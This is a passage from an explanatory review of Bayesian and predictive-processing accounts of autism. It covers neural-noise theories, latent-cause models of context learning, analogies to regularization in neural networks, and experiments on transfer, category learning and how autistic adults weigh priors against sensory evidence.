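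The evidence for low noise is also disputed. In *Response to Davis and Plaisted-Grant*, Manning and Baker discuss an experiment in which autistic people needed a slightly larger difference in contrast to detect it. Davis and Plaisted-Grant had attributed this to less noise, but standard models of contrast perception predict that more noise would cause it. In another experiment, autistic children were better than other children at judging the average direction of many moving dots. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that low noise makes each dot so distinct that the dots are difficult to combine.

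Gliga and colleagues suggest that low noise in autistic adults might develop to compensate for an earlier problem (abstract reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *Low noise in autism*). *High neural noise in autism* instead defends the hypothesis that autistic people have more neural noise. Dolan (2026), in *Brain “noise” during speech processing is linked to verbal communication skills*, describes a recent study in which autistic young people with more background brain activity tended to have more difficulty communicating. This correlation is among autistic people, so it cannot show whether they have more noise than others. Because that question is unsettled, the low-noise account is a weak basis for claims about how autistic people generalize.

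### Same scene or new scene?

The learners described so far apply one set of weights to everything. People and animals also seem to decide whether old knowledge applies, and one theory of how they decide gives precision a more direct role in transfer.

Gershman, Blei and Niv, in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010), propose that animals sort their experiences into groups, each with its own hidden ("latent") cause. In their main example, a rat learns in one box that a tone predicts a shock, then hears the tone without shocks in a second box until it stops reacting. When the rat returns to the first box, it reacts to the tone again. In the model, the rat has kept two sets of expectations and uses the box to infer which set applies.

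Before the model takes account of what an experience looks like, it gives each known cause a probability in proportion to how often that cause has occurred:

probability of known cause k = (past occurrences of k) / (t + α)

probability of a new cause = α / (t + α)

Here t is the number of past experiences, and α sets how readily the learner expects a new cause. With α = 1 and nine past visits, all to the same room, the probability of a new cause is 1/10. The learner then uses Bayes' theorem to combine these probabilities with how well each cause explains the present evidence.

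Suppose that on the tenth visit an object stands 2 units from its usual place. In a new scene, it is equally likely to be anywhere along a 20-unit shelf, so every position has a probability density of 0.05. In the familiar scene, the learner expects its position to follow a bell curve around the usual place. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman et al.) uses bell curves similarly in a later version of the model.

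If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 2, its density 2 units from the centre is 0.121. Then:

probability of same scene = (0.9 × 0.121) / (0.9 × 0.121 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.96

If the standard deviation is 0.5, a move of 2 units is four standard deviations. The density falls to 0.00027, and the probability that the scene is the same falls to 0.05. Both learners started with a prior probability of 0.9 that the scene would be the same. That probability drops below 0.5 once the object has moved about 1.6 units for the stricter learner and about 5.4 units for the more tolerant one.

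The decision affects everything else the learner knows about the room. Suppose both learners have found that a switch in the familiar room works 95% of the time, and would give an unknown switch a 50% chance of working. The model averages its predictions over the possible causes, weighted by their probabilities. So before trying the switch, the tolerant learner expects it to work with probability 0.93, and the stricter one with probability 0.52.

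The stricter learner behaves much as Van de Cruys and colleagues' theory predicts. But with the broad prior from the lamp example, which gives the expected position a standard deviation of 6, the probability of the same scene is still 0.92, so a person with broad priors should still treat the room as familiar. An experiment could test this difference.

A learner can use context poorly if it splits its experience into too few categories, as well as too many. When Gershman, Blei and Niv set α to zero, the model could not form new causes, and its reaction to the tone no longer depended on the box. Very young rats and rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, showed a similar pattern.

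The best direct evidence on how autistic people make such decisions doesn't fit a simple account of excessive splitting. In *Aberrant causal inference and presence of a compensatory mechanism in autism*, Noel, Shivkumar and colleagues (2022) asked autistic and non-autistic people, mostly teenagers, to locate a brief sound while a disk flashed up to 24 degrees away. When the two were close together, the flash pulled both groups' judgments of the sound's location towards it. At large distances, this pull levelled off in the non-autistic group, as it should if people conclude that the sound and the flash have separate sources, but it kept growing in the autistic group. Autistic participants thus seemed to treat the two as one event more often than others did.

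But when the researchers asked directly whether the sound and the flash came from the same source, autistic participants said yes less often, especially when the two were close together. Noel and colleagues suggest that the participants had learned to correct for their tendency to combine signals. *Atypical development of causal inference in autism inferred through a neurocomputational model* concludes instead that young autistic children are less likely to infer a common source, while most studies of older people have found no clear difference. Combining a flash with a beep is also much faster than recognizing a room, and the two processes could differ within the same person.

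### Where the translation breaks down

Weight decay is a prior over rules, whereas Pellicano and Burr's theory concerns priors in perception. Someone could have unusual priors of one kind and ordinary priors of the other.

In *Network Plasticity as Bayesian Inference*, Kappel, Habenschuss and colleagues (2015) model the brain with separate priors for perception and for the connections between neurons. Neural activity represents guesses about what is causing current sensations. Each connection changes through a pull towards explaining the input, a pull towards values its prior favours, and random fluctuation. A broader prior over connections would alter how the network learns without determining how broad its expectations are at a given moment. So if an autistic person resists a visual illusion, this is evidence about their perceptual priors, but it doesn't establish how strongly their learning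 is regularized.

Even in an artificial network, where a prior over the weights implies a prior over the activity of the units, the two priors can differ greatly. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) proves that a Gaussian prior on the weights gives the units priors with heavier tails in deeper layers. In the first layer, the implied penalty grows with the square of a unit's activity. In the second, it grows roughly with the absolute value, as with a Laplace prior, and in later layers it grows more slowly still. Knowing only that a network has "weak priors" is therefore not enough to work out the priors on its deeper units.

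The two kinds of prior can move in opposite directions. A network that overfits its training examples may predict its next input with extremely high confidence. Weak regularization would then have produced strong expectations, which is contrary to the weak-prior account but close to what Van de Cruys and colleagues propose.

*A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition* (2018) describes such a network. One setting controls how strongly training pushes the network's predictions to match the interpretation it forms after seeing the data. A high setting made the predictions very precise, and the paper suggests that similar overconfidence could explain why autistic people are often surprised by what others do. *Bridging the Gap between Probabilistic and Deterministic Models* (2017) describes an earlier model with a comparable setting, but links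 autism to low values. That model generalized best at intermediate values. In both models, the state compared with autism involves strong expectations, but it occurs at opposite ends of the setting, so the strength of a regularizing term is a poor guide to the strength of a network's expectations.

The argument from missing regularization also assumes that a learner without it will overfit. Large networks often do well on new examples of the same kind even when their designers add no penalty or noise and the networks have enough weights to memorize the training set. One explanation is the soft preference for simpler solutions that Wilson describes, which comes partly from the training procedure.

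The two-cue learner shows how this can happen. Without the penalty, if both weights start at zero, they end at 0.5 each, as they did with equal priors, because both cues are 1 in every example and each training step changes both weights equally. If the location weight learns nine times faster than the object weight, the weights end at 0.9 on location and 0.1 on the object. If they learn at the same rate but start at 0.3 on the object and −0.3 on the location, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. All three learners reach zero training error without explicit regularization, but when the object moves, the learner with 0.8 on the object loses a fifth of its response, and the one with 0.1 loses nine tenths.

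## Experiments on how autistic people transfer what they learn

Researchers can train a skill in one arrangement, change the arrangement, and measure whether autistic people lose more of the skill than others do. Few experiments do exactly this. In the best-known one, researchers moved a small visual target from one part of a screen to another.

### A target in a new place

The Transmitter's *Repetition may limit scope of skills in people with autism* describes a 2015 experiment in which Hila Harris and colleagues gave 10 autistic and 9 non-autistic adults a standard test of visual learning. White bars flashed on a black screen for a fraction of a second. All were horizontal except three diagonal bars in the upper left, and participants pressed a button to show whether those three were side by side or stacked. They did this hundreds of times a day for four days. On the fifth day the researchers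 moved the diagonal bars, and training continued at the new location for another four days.

A second image, called a mask, followed the bars. Each person's threshold was the shortest interval between the two at which they still reached a set accuracy, so a lower threshold means better performance.

People in general carry over little in this task. According to *Brief memory reactivations enable generalization of offline visual perceptual learning mechanisms*, what they learn is usually highly specific to the trained location. Non-autistic people have to relearn the task when the target moves, but they learn faster the second time, as Harris, Israeli and colleagues (2016) explain in *Response*. The autistic adults struggled to relearn it. Rea (2015), in *Training by Repetition Actually Prevents Learning for Those With Autism*, adds that they never learned the second location as well as the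 first. (The headline goes too far, since they learned the first location perfectly well by repetition.)

Harris and colleagues measured transfer by subtracting a person's average threshold at the first location from their average at the second. For someone who averages 130 milliseconds at the first location, an average of 120 at the second gives a score of −10, which means that some learning carried over. An average of 130 gives zero, as if the person had started afresh, and an average of 145 gives +15, which suggests that the earlier training interfered. Marlene Behrmann, one of the researchers, told The Transmitter that moving the target sent autistic people "back to square one". That would be a score of zero, but the autistic group scored above zero, so the surprising result is interference and not just a lack of transfer.

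The researchers repeated the experiment with 10 new autistic and 10 new non-autistic adults, mixing in "dummy" trials without diagonal bars. The difference disappeared, and both groups carried over some of their learning. David Heeger, another of the researchers, told Rea that repeated stimulation makes the visual system adapt, which ties learning to the adapted conditions, and that breaks in the repetition prevent this.

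The dummy trials never showed the target anywhere else, so nothing in the training indicated that location was irrelevant. The two-cue learner in the previous section could not improve under such conditions, because its problem was that object and location always occurred together. Something must therefore have helped the autistic adults other than what helped the robots that trained on scattered layouts.

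Mercado, Church and Seccia (2016), in *Perceptual learning in autism*, objected that the task was harder for the autistic group. The original experimenters had already lengthened the displays so that autistic adults could do the task well, but the autistic group still performed worse than the non-autistic group after a day of training. Autistic adults who trained with dummy trials started at about the same level as non-autistic adults who trained without them, and these two groups learned and transferred similarly. Poor transfer might therefore come from training on a more difficult discrimination. Mercado and colleagues also pointed out that both versions, with and without dummy trials, repeated the target equally often, so the number of repetitions cannot explain the difference.

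Harris and colleagues replied by comparing each person's transfer with their threshold on the first day. In the autistic group without dummy trials, the two were unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). In the other three groups, people who started with higher thresholds tended to transfer more, with correlations between −0.58 and −0.73. If initial difficulty were the explanation, people who started with higher thresholds should have transferred less.

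This reply weakens the objection but does not fully answer it. A high threshold on the first day raises the average that the transfer score subtracts, so some negative correlation is built into the measure. With about ten people, a correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.65. As for repetition, the dummy trials did not reduce the number of targets but did space them out, which could still limit adaptation. Harris and colleagues add that in earlier work dummy trials helped when the background bars were at 45 degrees to the target bars but not at 90 degrees, so the absence of a target cannot by itself explain the benefit.

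*A distinct route for efficient learning and generalization in autism* (2022) cut repetition much further. After autistic adults learned the task, they practised it in sessions of only five trials each, meant to reactivate the memory. They improved substantially, and the improvement carried over to an untrained location. Without the reactivations, autistic participants did not show efficient learning or transfer. Together with the dummy-trial result, this suggests that transfer depends heavily on how the training is done.

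### Familiar layouts

Moving one target is a small change, whereas contextual cueing experiments involve whole layouts. *Distributed attention beats the down-side of statistical context learning in visual search* describes the usual version, in which people search for a letter T among many Ls. Half of the layouts recur throughout the experiment and the rest are random. People gradually find the T faster in the recurring layouts, even though they usually cannot tell which layouts they have seen before.

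Autistic people seem to learn the layouts about as well as others. In a 2008 experiment by Barnes and colleagues, 14 autistic children were slower overall than 14 non-autistic children, but the groups did not differ in how much they learned from the repeated layouts. Bell et al. (2026) include this experiment in *A systematic review of statistical learning in autism spectrum disorder*.

In the abstract of their 2012 study, reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *Implicit learning of local context in autism spectrum disorder*, Kourkoulou and colleagues report that repeated layouts again helped autistic people to search. But autistic participants had difficulty adapting to new trials when the repeated layouts had drawn attention to local parts of the display instead of the whole.

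Of the experiments with autistic people, this one is most like moving the furniture in a familiar room. Its result fits the idea that learning tied to local detail transfers poorly. But the problem appeared after a particular kind of exposure, which indicates that it depends on how people see the layouts while learning them. Someone who sees the same layouts in a way that encourages attention to the whole might adapt normally.

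Zheng, Marek and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual cueing*, tested rearrangement more directly, though they did not study autism. They rotated layouts people had learned, or combined the distracting items' positions from two learned layouts into one. People still searched faster than in new layouts, with fewer eye movements and more direct paths to the target. Giving these displays to autistic people would be a good test of the theories. If a changed detail makes someone treat the whole scene as new, as Van de Cruys and colleagues' theory implies, this speed advantage should shrink or vanish.

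### Pictures that share some of their parts

In *Enhanced Discrimination of Novel, Highly Similar Stimuli by Adults with Autism*, Plaisted, O'Riordan and Baron-Cohen (1998) asked eight autistic and ten non-autistic adults to learn which of two pictures went with which key. Each picture showed seven identical beach balls on a blue rectangle. The pictures came in two families, and within each family three balls stayed in the same places while the other four moved. After 100 trials with one pair, participants had 40 trials to learn another pair from the same family and 40 to learn a pair from the other family.

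The non-autistic adults did better with the familiar family than with the unfamiliar one, so they had transferred some of what they had learned. The autistic adults did about equally well with both. They did worse than the non-autistic adults on the familiar family but better on the unfamiliar one, and by the end of the first 100 trials they were choosing correctly 95% of the time, compared with 79% for the non-autistic adults.

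Plaisted and colleagues had expected autistic people to benefit more than others from the earlier practice. To explain why this didn't happen, they proposed that autistic people process the features that distinguish two things well and the features they share poorly. The second pair from the familiar family would then have looked entirely new. They also considered whether the autistic adults had kept watching the part of the screen that had been informative before. This could explain the lack of benefit from practice, but not the better performance with the unfamiliar family.

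*Perceptual similarity in autism* disputes their interpretation. The four balls that moved during practice were the same four that moved in the new pair from that family, so anyone who had learned to concentrate on the differences should have had an advantage. Autistic participants may instead have been more willing to treat the test as a new task because the experimenter told them to. The procedure gives this some support, because just before the familiar family appeared, the experimenter warned participants that the pictures might now differ in another way and advised them to look at all the balls. A person who took this advice literally would have set aside what they had learned.

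The experiment in the same article, whose negative result the previous section mentioned, was designed to avoid such problems. Twelve autistic adults and a comparison group learned to sort ten rectangles into two categories by height and width. One rectangle was an exception, surrounded by members of the opposite category. People who perceive things as less alike should confuse the exception with its neighbours less often, but the autistic adults did not show this advantage.

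Shortcuts can also produce what looks like a problem with generalization. Klinger and Dawson taught children to tell apart categories of cartoon animals and then asked which of two new animals was the best example of its category. Typically developing children reliably chose the most average one, while autistic children chose at chance. But the categories differed in body shape, and one always had octagonal bodies, for instance. *Perceptual similarity in autism* points out that a child could use body shape to identify the category perfectly without learning anything about its average member. The robot with the bottle could similarly succeed in training without learning what the test measured.

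### Two patterns of category learning

A group average can hide large differences between individuals. In *Heterogeneity in perceptual category learning by high functioning children with autism*, Mercado, Church and colleagues (2015) had 56 autistic and 13 typically developing children play a game called ghost hunt. Each kind of ghost was a set of abstract shapes that a computer made by distorting a single shape, the prototype. In the standard version, children saw 30 shapes, half of them ghosts of the right kind, and learned from feedback which to accept. They then judged 60 new shapes without feedback.

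Some of the autistic children performed just like the typically developing children, while others had severe difficulty. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, about half of the autistic children had such difficulty, and IQ, language ability and scores on a standard diagnostic interview did not distinguish them from the other autistic children. In the new experiment, some children learned one set of ghosts normally but failed with another. A stable trait of the child, such as a permanently high weight on prediction errors, would not by itself explain this.

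The researchers classified children as atypical if they accepted at least 30% of the random shapes, which belonged to no category. Accepting too many random shapes is the opposite of over-specific generalization, and a child who accepted only close copies of the training shapes would have counted as typical. The atypical pattern may therefore show that a child had not learned the category, but it is not evidence that the child learned it too narrowly.

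A fixed cut-off also makes some switching inevitable. The test contained 30 random shapes, and a child had to accept nine to reach the cut-off. A child who accepted 25% of random shapes on average would reach nine by chance in about one test in three. But Mercado and colleagues describe the fluctuations as large, so chance near the cut-off is unlikely to explain all of them.

The two patterns may call for different teaching. In *Learning plasticity and atypical generalization in children* (2015), the children who generalized atypically learned more from a single prototype than from many examples, while autistic children who generalized normally did comparatively worse with the single prototype. A neural network model had predicted this. Nancy Minshew, one of Harris's co-authors, had recommended to Rea that autistic people learn what a dog is from a full range of dogs, but that may be the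 wrong way for some children to start.

### Near and far transfer

In the largest of the recent category experiments, *Altered category learning and reduced generalization in autistic adults*, Van Overwalle and colleagues (2025) taught 38 autistic and 38 non-autistic adults to categorize artificial shapes. The autistic adults learned more slowly but used similar strategies. Both groups could apply the categories to an extended version of the same range of shapes, but the autistic adults were significantly less accurate with an entirely new set.

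This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the high-precision account, in which people form a new category for every small deviation. People who learned that way should already have failed on the extended range. The adults who generalized less also tended to find uncertainty harder to tolerate, so their reaction to unfamiliar material may have contributed to the result, regardless of what they had learned about the shapes.

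Plaisted and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an experiment on social understanding by Swettenham (1996). He trained autistic children, children with Down's syndrome and typically developing children on a false-belief task, in which the child must predict how someone will act on a mistaken belief. All three groups learned the task and did equally well on two new versions of the same story. The autistic children failed three tasks that tested the same understanding with different materials, while the children with Down's syndrome did as well as the typically developing children. General learning disability therefore cannot explain the failure. But the autistic children may have solved the original story without reasoning about beliefs, in which case they had no understanding of beliefs to transfer.

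*Word meaning is complex* found that 80 autistic adults had more difficulty than 80 non-autistic adults in extending familiar words to new uses, but were better at learning new words when the task required no such extension. The Transmitter reported a similar strength in an experiment where shapes appeared in fixed pairs. Autistic adults later recognized the correct pair more than 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other adults. Autistic and non-autistic children of about 13 both scored around 60%.

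Other results are inconclusive or show no difference. Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Extraction and generalisation of category-level information during visual statistical learning*, showed sequences of photographs to 125 adults, 61 of them autistic. The autistic adults remembered the sequences slightly less well than the others, but it was unclear from the data whether they also had more trouble when the test required using the meaning of the scenes.

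### How large and how general the difference is

*Category learning in autistic individuals* (Wimmer, Steininger and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 studies with 1,220 autistic and 1,445 non-autistic participants. On average, autistic people scored 0.55 standard deviations lower on category learning (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.73). If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen autistic person would do better than a randomly chosen non-autistic person about 35% of the time.

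The true difference is probably smaller. Small studies reported larger disadvantages than big ones, as would be expected if studies that found no difference were published less often. Results also varied widely. In one study by Nader and colleagues, the differences on individual measures ranged from 5.18 standard deviations in favour of the non-autistic group to 1.94 in favour of the autistic group. Neither age, IQ nor the type of task explained the variation.

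Half of the studies had about 41 participants or fewer. With 41 participants, a study that compares two separate groups, as these do, has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Wimmer and colleagues put the chance at 88%, but their calculation is for a test that compares paired measurements. With ten people per group, as in Harris's experiment, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. So if the true difference is 0.55 standard deviations, every significant result from a sample that small overestimates it.

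Besides transfer, the average includes how quickly people learn a category and how readily they switch between sorting rules, so someone could score low without having trouble applying what they have learned. None of these figures measures how much more performance drops for autistic people than for non-autistic people when a scene changes.

Autistic people seem to have little difficulty picking up regularities. Bell et al. reviewed 37 studies of statistical learning, in which people absorb patterns such as which syllables or shapes tend to follow one another. They found few differences in behaviour apart from slower reactions in autistic participants. One of the exceptions was a study of 55 autistic children aged 6 to 12, which found lower accuracy in learning which syllables belong together. An earlier meta-analysis, *Statistical Learning in Specific Language Impairment and Autism Spectrum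 Disorder*, found an average difference of 0.11 standard deviations in favour of the autistic groups, too small to distinguish from zero.

The evidence indicates that autistic people are, on average, moderately worse at learning categories, and that they transfer less of what they learn under some conditions, especially when the new material is very different or the training was highly repetitive. It does not support a general inability to transfer. Many autistic participants generalized normally, and in the experiment with the most striking difference between groups, changes to the training removed that difference.

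These conclusions apply mainly to autistic people without intellectual disability. Of the 30 studies in Bell et al.'s review that reported overall or nonverbal ability, 26 tested people in the average range, and males outnumbered females in every sample for which gender was reported. As many as 30% of autistic people speak few or no words, and researchers have rarely included them. Including them would require a different comparison group. Plaisted and colleagues note that people with moderate to severe learning disabilities often transfer skills poorly whether or not they are autistic, so researchers who compared autistic people with such disabilities to typically developing people could mistake an effect of learning disability for an effect of autism.

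## Experiments on whether autistic people use weaker priors

Poor transfer can have many causes, so it is only indirect evidence about how autistic people weigh expectations against what they sense. Other experiments measure this weighting directly. Researchers typically give people a reason to expect something, show them unclear evidence, and check how far their answers move towards the expectation. *10 years of Bayesian theories of autism* (Angeletos Chrysaitis and Seriès, 2023) reviews the first decade of this work.

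### What the first decade adds up to

Angeletos Chrysaitis and Seriès looked for peer-reviewed articles in English, published from 2012 to 2021, that referred to Bayesian or predictive-coding theories in the title, abstract or keywords. Each article had to report on autistic people, or on non-autistic people who had filled in the Autism Quotient, a questionnaire about autistic traits. They found 85 articles and dropped two because the prior under study had not influenced anyone, which left 83.

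The theories differ in detail, so the reviewers tested only the claim most of them share, that priors are imprecise relative to sensory evidence in autism. *Examining and Extending Bayesian Theories of Autism* (Angeletos Chrysaitis, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the review, reports 92 findings from experiments that clearly involved both a prior and sensory evidence. Of these, 51% showed no significant difference, 37% supported the shared claim and 7% pointed the opposite way. The rest had no clear interpretation.

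That slight majority is due in large part to studies of autistic traits in the general population, where 10 findings supported the claim, 18 showed no difference and 1 showed the opposite. In comparisons between autistic and non-autistic groups, 26 findings supported the claim, 28 showed no difference and 5 showed the opposite.

A null result from a small experiment is only weak evidence that the groups don't differ. The median group comparison had 44 participants, and group membership typically explained about 5% of the variance in the results. Between two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations, which an experiment with 22 people per group would detect roughly one time in three. The review's estimate of statistical power is similar, at 32% (plausible range 13% to 55%). So even if every experiment had tested a real difference, most would have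 missed it. The real differences may also be smaller than 0.46, because the reviewers often had to use a measure of effect size that ignores direction.

Chance alone would not produce these counts either. If autistic people did not differ, about 2.5% of findings would be significant in each direction. The 37% is far above that, though a preference among journals for positive results could have inflated it. The 7% is also too high. If all the experiments had measured one real difference with about 40% power, only about one finding in ten thousand would be significant in the wrong direction. More likely, the difference depends on the task.

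### Old priors and new ones

The results vary with where the prior came from. People bring some priors to an experiment, such as the assumption that light comes from above, which makes a shaded disc look like a bump or a dent. Croydon and colleagues tested 18 people per group and found that this assumption influenced autistic and non-autistic participants equally. Most other experiments on long-standing, non-social priors also found no difference. Pellicano and Burr illustrate their theory with a roof-tile example that relies on such priors, so these results count against the theory in that kind of case.

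When people picked up a prior during the experiment without being told about it, the results were evenly split between supporting and opposing the idea that autistic people use weaker priors. When the experimenter stated the rule, most results again showed no difference. Angeletos Chrysaitis and Seriès suggest that autistic people may have trouble acquiring a prior implicitly, and that conscious strategies make up for this once someone explains the rule. However, they note that this conflicts with research on learning, which has tended to find implicit learning intact in autism and explicit learning impaired.

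A prior formed during an experiment can have little influence either because a person gives it little weight or because they never learned it properly. In one experiment, Angeletos Chrysaitis varied what he told participants about a regularity. The instructions affected their priors until the end of the task, mostly by drawing attention to the regularity, and had similar effects whether or not they were true. Autistic traits did not predict how strongly the priors biased participants' answers, but there were hints that participants with more of these traits felt less certain about regularities they had to discover themselves.

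Skewes and Gebauer had 16 autistic and 19 non-autistic people sort sounds by location when one category was more common. The review lists the study as showing no group difference in the bias towards the common category (p = 0.22), but Fazioli and three colleagues (2025) cite it as evidence that autistic people favoured the common category less.

### Varying priors and senses separately

Fazioli and colleagues varied the prior and the quality of the evidence independently to separate their effects. Participants briefly saw a striped patch and decided whether it belonged to category A, whose tilts averaged 86°, or category B, whose tilts averaged 94°. Tilts in each category had a standard deviation of 5°, so the categories overlapped. The experimenters told participants how common each category would be.

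With perfect vision, the best dividing line is 90° when the categories are equally common and 93.4° when A is three times as common as B. If vision adds noise with a standard deviation of 5°, the line in the unequal case should move further, to 96.9°, because the prior should have more influence when the evidence is weaker. Someone with a weak prior would move the line too little.

The 31 autistic and 46 non-autistic adults in the analysis moved their lines by similar amounts, and both groups moved them further when the stripes were faint. Both groups also departed from the ideal to the same degree, and the data on this were about 14 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. The autistic group was slightly worse at judging tilt at two of the seven contrast levels. These results are evidence against both broad priors and sharper senses in autism.

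A second experiment tested whether people know how noisy their own vision is. Both categories were now centred on horizontal, with standard deviations of 3° and 12°. With perfect vision, the best rule is to assign any tilt within 5.2° of horizontal to the narrower category. With visual noise of 5°, that limit should widen to 8.3°. A person who overtrusted their senses would widen it too little, but the 27 autistic participants widened theirs as much as the 40 non-autistic participants. This is unusually direct evidence against the version of the high-precision account in which people misjudge how reliable their senses are.

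The evidence is limited because the priors were explicit, the participants were adults without intellectual disability, and the autistic group was mostly male while the comparison group was mostly female.

An experiment in Zurich, designed to compare the four candidate mechanisms listed earlier, had a different outcome. The 47 autistic and 50 non-autistic adults first judged whether a cloud of moving dots drifted left or right. The autistic group was neither more accurate nor faster, which is evidence against the idea that autistic people have sharper senses.

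An arrow then appeared before the dots. It pointed the right way 85% of the time in some phases and only 15% of the time in others. An arrow that is usually wrong is just as informative as one that is usually right, once a participant has noticed the pattern. The arrow helped the non-autistic group, especially when the motion was hardest to see, but not the autistic group. When the dots moved completely at random, autistic participants were less likely to choose the direction the arrow currently implied. They also reported less confidence in the direction it implied.

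The Zurich researchers concluded that autistic people have imprecise priors. Their data fit that conclusion, but participants had to work out what the arrow meant while its meaning kept changing, so the autistic group may have been less sure of the current rule. Fazioli and colleagues removed that step by telling participants how common each category was, and found no difference between the groups. Because the tasks also differ in other ways, the two experiments are only weak evidence that autistic people differ more in forming a prior under uncertain conditions than in combining it with evidence.

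The Zurich team found no sign that autistic participants clung to the arrow's original meaning. If anything, the non-autistic group did so more. But when the meaning changed every 14 trials, non-autistic participants reduced their reliance on the arrow more than autistic participants did. This effect appeared in accuracy and reported confidence but not in two other measures.

### Priors that adjust less to context

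Van de Cruys and colleagues' theory predicts that autistic people will have trouble changing how much weight they give to a prior, even when the prior is strong.

*Reduced Context Updating but Intact Visual Priors in Autism* describes a test with 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults. They imagined someone throwing a coin at the middle of a pond, saw five splashes, and guessed where the coin had landed. One thrower was accurate and the other was not, and a message before each block identified the thrower. When the splashes were close together, a participant who used all the information perfectly would give the splashes a weight K of 0.46 with the accurate thrower and 0.91 with the poor one.

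On average, autistic and non-autistic participants gave the splashes the same weight, contrary to both the weak-prior account and Brock's idea of sharper senses. But non-autistic participants changed their weights more between throwers (0.50 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.19 for autistic participants). Autistic participants' weights also varied more from trial to trial.

In a simpler task afterwards, only the splashes mattered. The 21 autistic participants who completed it gave answers that leaned more towards the middle of the pond than those of 24 non-autistic participants, as if the autistic group were still using the old prior. Theories that autistic people have broad priors or sharper senses would not predict this.

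The finding of intact priors is less secure than the article's title suggests. It rests on the K/(1 − K) calculation described earlier. This ratio is 9 when K is 0.9 and 19 when K is 0.95, so a small error in K can more than double the result. Because the measure is so noisy, finding no group difference is weak evidence that priors are intact. The announcements also pose a problem for Van de Cruys and colleagues, who expect autistic people to cope when told that the situation has changed. However, participants still had to learn how accurate each thrower was.

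Other experiments use the time-order effect. Suppose someone compares the frequencies of two tactile stimuli in a series that averages 30 Hz. The first is 26 Hz, but by the time the second arrives, the memory of the first has drifted towards the average, to about 27 Hz. A second stimulus of 24 Hz then seems 3 Hz lower, which is easy to notice, while one of 28 Hz seems only 1 Hz higher. The difference in accuracy between such pairs shows how strongly the average acts as a prior.

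Behaviorist Book Club's *Priors Bias Perceptual Decisions in Autism, But Are Less Flexibly Adjusted* reprints the abstract of a 2021 experiment that tested this effect in vision, with 26 autistic and 31 non-autistic adults. When stimuli cover a narrow range, their average is a better guide and should have more influence, as it did in the non-autistic group. The autistic group also learned and used the average, but it influenced them equally whether the range was narrow or broad. A uniformly broad prior would have made the effect weak in both conditions, so the result favours inflexible precision.

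*Disentangling sensory precision and prior expectation of change in autism* (Sapey-Triomphe, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) used touch to test predictions from Van de Cruys and colleagues' theory. If autistic people give prediction errors a high and fixed weight, they should form an unusually precise prior during a long stable period and be slow to give it up after a change.

In the stable experiment, the average influenced the 16 autistic participants more than the 17 non-autistic ones, with scores of 47 and 30 on the researchers' index. All but two autistic participants scored above the non-autistic median. The weak-prior account predicts the opposite, and the result also conflicts with the idea that autistic people always give sensory evidence extra weight.

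In another experiment, with 17 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults, the average frequency dropped from 30 to 26 Hz without warning. In the next block, non-autistic participants' answers were drawn towards 25.4 Hz and autistic participants' towards 27.4 Hz. One block later, the gap was 0.9 Hz. The evidence for slower updating is weak, since the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the groups differed as if they did not. The groups did not differ in how strongly the prior influenced their answers in this experiment.

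The same researchers found no difference in how well the groups could tell frequencies apart. But when they repeatedly measured the faintest stimulus each person could feel, the autistic participants' results varied much less. The sharper-senses theory predicts this consistency. The researchers think the non-autistic participants' results varied more because they got used to the stimulus, which the autistic participants did not seem to do. That would fit the failure of sensory attenuation that Lawson, Rees and Friston propose.

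### Revising the prior too much

Shi, Allenmark and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Processing in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, showed 32 autistic and 32 non-autistic adults a yellow disc for 0.1 to 1.9 seconds and asked them to reproduce its duration. Each person did two sessions with the same set of durations, which drifted slowly from trial to trial in one session and came in random order in the other.

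The researchers' model gives each new duration two weights. The first determines how much the duration counts in the current answer, and the second how much it shifts the average that the person expects next time. The groups did not differ in the first weight. The second was 0.40 in the autistic group and 0.30 in the non-autistic group (p = 0.04). If someone expects 1 second and sees 1.5, the expectation rises to 1.2 seconds with a weight of 0.40 and to 1.15 with 0.30.

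Over whole sessions, the prior influenced both groups equally, but in the first half of each session it influenced the autistic group less. Short experiments might therefore find weaker priors in autistic people when longer ones would find no difference between the groups, which could explain some of the conflicting results in the literature.

This result counts against permanently broad priors, but also against inflexible precision. Both groups gave new durations more weight in the random session, by a similar amount. The autistic participants also revised their priors faster than others did, while those in the touch experiment seemed to revise theirs more slowly. Shi and colleagues also cite a tone experiment by Lieder and colleagues in which autistic people gave the most recent stimulus less weight than others did.

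Averages may hide individuals who respond very differently. In the random session, three of the 32 autistic participants relied almost entirely on their priors, reproducing nearly the same duration every time, whatever they had just seen. These three had responded normally in the other session.

### Tests of overestimated volatility

In a 2017 experiment by Lawson, Mathys and Rees, 24 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults heard tones that predicted whether they would see a house or a face. Unexpected pictures raised the autistic group's error rate less than the non-autistic group's. The researchers used a model called the hierarchical Gaussian filter, which describes a person's beliefs about which picture will appear, how well the tone predicts it, and how quickly that relationship changes. The autistic adults learned faster about change but learned less from individual surprises. Among 57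 people from the general population, autistic traits did not predict how much unexpected pictures affected error rates.

Later studies have mostly not found that autistic people think the world is more changeable than non-autistic people do. In *Children on the autism spectrum update their behaviour* (2017), 34 autistic and 32 non-autistic children learned how likely treasure chests were to contain a reward. Shi and colleagues note that both groups adapted appropriately when the chances became more changeable.

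In a brain-imaging study published in 2023, 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults learned to predict which way two dots would rotate after a high or low tone. The tone indicated the correct direction 75% of the time, and the link between tone and direction reversed every 16 to 32 trials. Autistic participants predicted the rotation correctly 73% of the time and non-autistic participants 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups' estimated learning rates, including the rate for volatility, did not differ either. When the dots jumped so that either direction was possible, both groups tended to see the rotation they expected. However, activity in three brain regions tracked high-level predictions more closely in autistic adults, so the groups may differ in processing without a visible effect on behaviour.

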